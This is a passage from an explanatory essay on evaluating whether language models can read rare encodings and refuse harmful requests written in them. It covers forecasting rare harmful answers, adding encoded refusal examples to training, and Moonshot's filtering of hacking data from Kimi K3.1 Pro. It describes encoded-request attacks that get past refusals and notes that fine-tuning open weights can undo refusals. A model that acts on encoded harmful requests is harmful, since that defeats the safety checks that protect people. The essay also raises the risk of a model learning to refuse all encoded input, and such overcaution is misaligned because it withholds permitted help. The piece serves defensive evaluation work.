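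The study suggests a better way to count ciphers. The number of times a subject and its answer appeared together predicted the quality of the representation better than the total count of either. For a cipher, the closest equivalent is a coded message near its solution, which is also what a model would need to practice decoding. Infini-gram can count documents in which two strings appear within 1,000 tokens of each other, so an evaluator could search for common words alongside their coded forms. Some coded words have other meanings, as McCoy's team found with "rsno", so someone would still have to read a sample of the results.

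### From capability to rare safety failures

Once a forecast has identified encodings that a model can probably use, an evaluator can compare how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests in each one. A small test may miss rare failures. If one harmful request in 1,000 gets a harmful answer, a test of 100 harmful requests will find no failures about 90 percent of the time, but a service that receives a million harmful requests will give about 1,000 harmful answers.

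Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict these failures from small tests. A model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on another attempt. They therefore estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request instead of recording a single pass or fail. They then looked at how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. They found that it roughly follows

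−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that the evaluator estimates from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.1 percent chance of a harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 percent chance. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q falls from 3 to 2, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two-thirds. The next two values are 1.33 and 0.89, which correspond to chances of 4.6 percent for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 13 percent for the riskiest in 100,000.

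Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, mostly by measuring the probability of a specific harmful statement about a dangerous substance. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the numbers of requests they tried, it was within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

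Forecasts can also help evaluators decide how to spend a testing budget. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose whether a cheap model or a better, more expensive one should write test requests. They chose the model that would find the riskier request in 63 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent if they had always made the choice that was more often right. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right in 79 percent of cases.

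The method assumes that future requests will resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of request, and they note that people may adapt their requests to the model. A test on a thousand English requests therefore can't predict how often the model will fail in Khmer or base64. The evaluator has to test each form separately, so it helps to know from the counts which forms are worth testing.

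### What breaks a forecast

The most basic problem is that developers rarely disclose their training data. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, but researchers can't tell from a public corpus what the models were trained on. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot credited better data recipes, among other changes, with making K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. A change in the data recipe could make any variant more or less common in the training data than it is on the web.

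To try to solve this, Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate how often a term appeared in OLMo's training text from how neatly OLMo represented related facts. They then applied it to GPT-J. For single terms, 65 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 31 percent for guessing the average count.

Some estimates were far off, however. The method estimated 974,550 mentions of the constellation Boötes, when the true number was 2,817. For Princess Diana, who had 27,094 mentions, it estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's. It was also barely better than guessing at the counts for pairs of terms, which matter most for learning a fact. The method requires access to the weights, so outsiders couldn't use it on most commercial models.

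Skills can appear at very different frequencies in synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, than on the web. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on hacking tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Moonshot trained it mostly on answers from Claude. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so those answers would contain little about it. This is a conjecture about K3, but a skill that is common on the web could plausibly become rare in training data because another company's model refused to demonstrate it.

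*Why Larger Models Learn More* notes that developers can also use post-training to give small models skills they failed to pick up in pretraining. Even a small amount of post-training data can contain exactly the right example. In one case, a model's solution to a competition problem included a calculation that OLMoTrace found word for word in the post-training data, which made up only 1.6 billion of 4.6 trillion training tokens. A count of pretraining data alone would have missed this match.

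Tools weaken the link between frequency and skill, since a model that can run code can write a program to decode a message. Instructions and solved examples in the prompt can have a similar effect, as they did for GPT-4 in base-8 addition and in decoding rare shift ciphers. A forecast therefore applies only to a particular prompt and set of tools.

Post-training, tools and better prompts mostly make a model better at using an encoding than the encoding's frequency in the pretraining data would suggest. Underestimating capability is the worse error for safety, because an evaluator who expects a model to fail at reading an encoding may not test whether it refuses harmful requests written in it. It is safer to measure capability by giving the model a clear explanation of the encoding, solved examples and any tools that users will have, and to skip the safety test only if the model still fails.

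### Adding rare forms to safety data

If a developer finds a form that the model understands but its safety training doesn't cover, they can add safety examples in that form. This need not take much data. Five hundred examples in each of 40 forms would total 20,000, less than a quarter of the number of safety prompts in Olmo 3's instruction tuning, and a program can produce the encoded ones.

The frequency experiments offer some indirect support for this. *Why Larger Models Learn More* suggests that increasing a task's frequency may teach it more efficiently than building a larger model. Because long gaps between examples slowed learning, mixing the new safety examples evenly through training should work better than adding them in one block. But refusals may not follow the same pattern as the simple tasks in those experiments.

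Ordinary preference tuning barely helped Llama in Swahili, so safety examples may do just as little in an encoding that the model can hardly read.

Training on coded requests paired with relevant refusals could also teach the model to read the encoding. With a large set of these examples, the model might learn to use an encoding it could hardly use before. This would do more harm than good if the model learned to decode requests more reliably than it learned to refuse harmful ones. Developers can reduce the risk by starting with encodings that the model already understands.

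To find out whether the training generalizes, developers should leave some forms out of the new data and test the model on them afterward. If refusals improve only in the included forms, developers will have to keep adding new ones. If refusals also improve in the others, a varied sample may be enough, as it was for the small network that learned to solve new cryptograms. The data and the test should both include harmless encoded requests, because a model could otherwise learn to refuse anything encoded.

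### Removing material from pretraining

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning a dangerous skill by removing text about it from the training data. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more heavily trained version of K3 released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, says the decision came amid growing fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking.

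Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. They also kept its score below that of DeepSeek's model, which it would otherwise have beaten, so Moonshot met its stated aim on this test. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

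This comparison is unusually informative because Moonshot tested versions with and without the cuts, but it doesn't show why so much of the skill remained. The filter may have missed relevant text, or K3 may already have learned some of the skill before the additional training began. A model that can find and fix a bug also has much of what it needs to exploit one, and a company that wants to sell a good coding model won't remove the text that teaches debugging.

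When a model's weights are public, removing data is harder to undo than teaching refusals. People can download the model and train it further, which may undo its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. To restore a skill that the model never learned, someone has to supply the missing training. How much training that takes depends on how much related skill is left. At 81 percent, K3.1 Pro may not need much more to recover what the filter removed.

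Filtering encodings out of the training data would probably achieve even less. Deleting every page that mentions base64 would make the model worse at a format that programmers use every day, and anyone could still explain the format in a prompt.
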